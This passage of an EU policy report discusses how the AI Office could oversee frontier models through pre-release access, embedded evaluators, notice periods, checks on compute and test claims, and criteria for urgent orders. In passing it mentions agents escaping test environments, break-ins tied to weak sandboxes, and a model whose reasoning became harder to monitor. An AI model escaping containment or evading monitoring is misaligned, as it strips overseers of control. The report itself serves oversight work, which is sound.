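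In the ten-week illustration, the Commission needed four weeks of testing before it could request a stronger filter. If officials could use Larkfield 4 from 4 May, when the external evaluators start, they could have their first results by release day. However, these informal tests might not count as the Commission evaluation required for such a request. To address this, the AI Office could consult the AI Board on release day, repeat the decisive tests on the released version and then ask Larkfield for comments. If the Board took one week, the tests one and the comments two, the Office could request the filter on 29 June rather than 10 August. The repeat tests would also show whether Larkfield had changed the model since May.

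The AI Office can ask for this access in a structured dialogue, but it probably cannot demand it. Article 92 refers to access to "the" model concerned, which suggests that access covers one evaluation at a time. A company could also cite the exemption for testing before release as a reason to refuse.

A provider could object that every extra connection to an unreleased model gives thieves another way to steal it, and that officials would see faults its engineers already planned to fix. Limiting the account to nearly finished versions would reduce both problems but leave less time for testing.

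### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Testing a model through an outside account shows how it behaves, but not which tests the company abandoned or how well it isolates its agents. Hungary wants a European team inside the companies that could see both. *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026), a report on Hungary's technology minister, describes a "Frontier AI Safety Team" of EU experts who would take part while companies develop and test their models, and could slow or stop the risky ones. According to Calea Europeană, a Hungarian paper from October called for independent evaluators whom the authorities had vetted and cleared beforehand, and for national contact points in case a provider loses control of a model. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that the evaluators' presence would be compulsory.

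In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily committed the company to a similar arrangement with embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). How useful these pledges are to the Commission depends on the contracts. If Anthropic chose the evaluators and bound them to secrecy, they might improve its decisions without telling the AI Office anything, whereas Hungary's team would answer to the EU.

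Companies can also withdraw voluntary access when it is inconvenient. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before release, only days before it promised to embed evaluators. She accepts that the company may have made both decisions in good faith, but is concerned that oversight relies on that good faith for work regulators should be doing.

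Embedded evaluators are the best of these options for dealing with harm during internal use. They might have noticed the weak test environments before the break-ins of July 2026, and they could certainly have shortened what followed, because someone on site could have answered several of the Commission's November questions within a week.

A revised Code could require signatories to admit evaluators whom the AI Office approves. A compulsory scheme would need a change to the Act, since the Commission cannot inspect a model provider's premises. EU officials also cannot exercise official powers in California without American consent, so the EU could only make accepting the evaluators a condition of selling models in Europe. If the evaluators could stop a model, as Hungary proposes, the scheme would have much of the force of a licence, because they could act before anyone had proved an infringement.

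Staffing would be difficult even without that power. Placing two evaluators at each of the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's drafters had in mind would take 10 to 30 people, while the AI Office's whole safety unit has just over 40. To guard against capture, the EU would need to move evaluators between companies, and it would lose some of what they had learned with each move.

### A short notice period before release

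Signatories already promise the AI Office a Model Report, but it can arrive on release day or up to 15 business days later. A notice period would require the report before release. Larkfield would deliver the full report by 18 May, ten business days before its planned release on 1 June, and could then release the model on schedule unless the Commission took formal action. At present the AI Office might have to wait until 22 June, so it would get the report up to five weeks earlier.

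Unlike a licence, this would give the Commission no new power to refuse a release. To stop one, it would still need grounds for an urgent order, but it would have the evidence while the model was still inside the company. It might also be able to persuade Larkfield to wait without using its powers.

The closest existing arrangement is the voluntary American review, which lasts up to 30 days. The AI Office could informally ask providers for their release dates, and some would probably share them. Setting a deadline for the full report would require a new commitment in the Code, and a deadline that bound Meta or DeepSeek would require a change to the Act.

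The main objection is delay. Larkfield would have to finish its external evaluation by 18 May instead of 1 June, so the evaluators would have to start by 20 April. If the company could not bring its own work forward, it would lose two weeks of sales, or about €7 million if a month's delay costs €15 million, as assumed earlier. It would also have to leave the model largely unchanged during those two weeks. Such a rule would need exceptions for security fixes, which should reach users immediately, and probably for small updates.

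The AI Office could keep up with reading the reports. With two weeks' notice for each of the six models of September 2026, it would have had about three reports open at once, compared with seven cases under a 90-day review. But two weeks would rarely be enough to repeat a difficult biological test, so notice works best when the Office also has access to the model.

### Checking claims about computation and test results

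More reports don't help much if officials cannot tell whether they are accurate. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results. According to Uuk's summary, the letter also called on the Commission to follow up its information requests with its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the appeal.

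Officials could roughly estimate a model's training computation from the hardware used. Suppose a company claims that a model stayed below the threshold of 10^25 operations, but its records show that it trained the model for 60 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of a million billion operations a second. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 5.2 × 10^25 operations. Even at a third of full speed, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^25, and officials could ask the company to explain the difference. The estimate would help them decide what to investigate, but it would not prove that the declaration was false, because chips can sit idle or run other jobs.

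Officials can learn a lot about test results by rerunning a small random sample. If one in ten results in a Model Report were wrong, rerunning 20 at random would give officials an 88% chance of finding at least one error, provided that each rerun was reliable. Sampling cannot reveal a test that the company left out of the report, so officials would also need the log of every evaluation the company started, including those it abandoned.

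The Commission's existing powers cover most of this, but not a cloud company's usage records, so obtaining those needs a change to the Act. They would be the best check on the provider's own records. A revised Code could speed up the work by requiring signatories to keep test logs and computation records in one format.

Providers could fairly object that a complete log reveals their research methods, and that a rerun with slightly different settings may give a different score even if the provider was honest. The AI Office would have to publish how large a difference it considers suspicious. Verification also takes staff away from work on new models, but checking three companies' records may make all the others more careful, as tax audits do.

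### A public taxonomy of safety decisions

An accurate test result can still mislead, because it depends on how the testers chose to count. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. When a model refuses a dangerous request during a capability test, the testers cannot tell whether it could have completed the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes to avoid underestimating the model. If a model completed 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refused 50 and failed 20, OpenAI would report a score of 80%, while a company that counted refusals as failures would report 30%.

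She proposes a public taxonomy of the points at which a provider has to make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. The AI Office would maintain it. Providers would remain free to decide as they liked, but would state what they had decided at each point and on what principle. Officials could then compare companies, see which were outliers and ask why. She suggests adding the system to the next revision of the Code, and thinks a first version could start from documents that companies have already published.

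Another of her examples shows how this could save time. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. It still began releasing the model on 3 September, relying mainly on Astra's alignment, meaning how closely its aims match what its developers intended. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. If the Model Report had included a standard entry on monitoring, with OpenAI's reasons for accepting the decline, officials would have had a starting point for their questions in September.

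The AI Office can publish the taxonomy without waiting for the Code and use it as a template for information requests. However, an explained decision can still be a bad one. Providers may also learn to write safe, uninformative answers, especially if rivals and lawyers can read them. The taxonomy would not test anything, but it would save the AI Office a round of questions.

### Published criteria for urgent orders

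Neither officials nor companies have a worked-out idea of what evidence would justify an interim measure. Guidelines could give examples:

- a systemic-risk model released without notification, when other tests suggest a dangerous ability;
- a provider that never tested for one of the four risks named in the Code and faces credible reports of misuse;
- an agent that escaped from a test environment that the company continues to use unchanged.

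Officials can collect evidence faster if they have already agreed on what they need, and a whistleblower would know which facts to send. The guidelines could also limit how long each order can last and set a date for reviewing it, since the regulation does neither. This would address some of CCIA Europe's complaints about safeguards for providers.

The Commission can publish guidelines on its own authority. They would have some force, because the Court of Justice has held that the Commission cannot depart from its published rules of practice without giving reasons. But guidelines could not settle whether the Commission has the power to create these orders. Only a court can decide that, unless legislators write the power into the Act.

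Companies may respond to the examples by staying just outside them, and nobody can list dangers that have not yet appeared. The Commission would therefore have to say that the list is incomplete, which makes it less predictable for companies. It should still be better than no list, because without one, the first urgent case will begin with officials and lawyers arguing about the standard of proof.

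### Using other governments' test results

The AI Office does not need to run every test itself. Von der Leyen's plan for joint evaluation with Britain and Canada could give it early access to the findings of Britain's AI Security Institute. Christoph describes a wider forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States, the EU and others are developing shared approaches to testing and documentation. The signatories of the November letter also want the EU to back Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI.

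Shared results could save about four weeks of testing, or let the Office spend those weeks on a risk that the UK had not examined. The methods would have to be comparable, and *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (Axios, 2026) reports that the EU and the UK were still fine-tuning theirs in July 2026.

Under current law, the AI Office can use a British result as evidence, for instance as a reason to open its own evaluation. It cannot treat the result as a Commission evaluation and immediately request a filter. For that, the Commission would have to appoint the British testers as its experts, with the usual checks for conflicts of interest, or legislators would have to amend Article 93.

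The biggest risk of sharing findings is that companies might give the British institute less access if its findings went automatically to a regulator that can impose fines. Anthropic has already shown that it can withhold a model. It may work better for the institute to pass on only severe findings and to tell the company that it will do so.

### Confidentiality, cost and American opposition

Several of these options would expose more of a company's secrets to more people. A provider's best argument against them is that a leak of model weights or of a dangerous test result would harm the public as well as the company. The EU can address much of this concern by testing on the company's own machines and keeping the most sensitive results there. Cost is a weaker objection for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training, but it matters for a smaller provider such as Larkfield. A delayed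 release costs more than the paperwork.

The United States could obstruct the options that depend on access. In June 2026 the US administration restricted non-American users' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called this a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. A similar order could close the AI Office's standing account overnight or keep European evaluators out of a laboratory. The Commission could still publish a taxonomy and criteria for urgent orders. It could also demand records, though a provider might say that American law prevented it from handing some of them over.

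Washington's objections go beyond access. Trump has complained about EU enforcement against American companies and dismissed the alarm about AI safety. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that US officials and some technology executives argue that slowing down could give China an advantage. That argument is strong against a general slowdown but much weaker against a request for test logs, which delays nothing. But the first compulsory measure would probably fall on an American company, and the American government may not distinguish a request for logs from a slowdown.

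According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that Brussels hoped for an easier partner after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. On 1 December several EU ministers called for an international agreement on AI safety. Newsbomb reported that France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that safety was a matter for other regions.

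European governments are less united than this suggests. At the Dublin summit in November, the Latvian prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said there were much more important things than AI, and the discussion soon turned to Ukraine, according to Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. A change to the Act needs approval from a majority of those governments and from the Parliament. The last change, the Digital Omnibus, mostly gave companies more time, and it took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025 to its entry into force in July 2026. If the Commission proposed a notice period in January 2027 and it passed as quickly, the rule would take effect in September, three months after the release of Larkfield 4.
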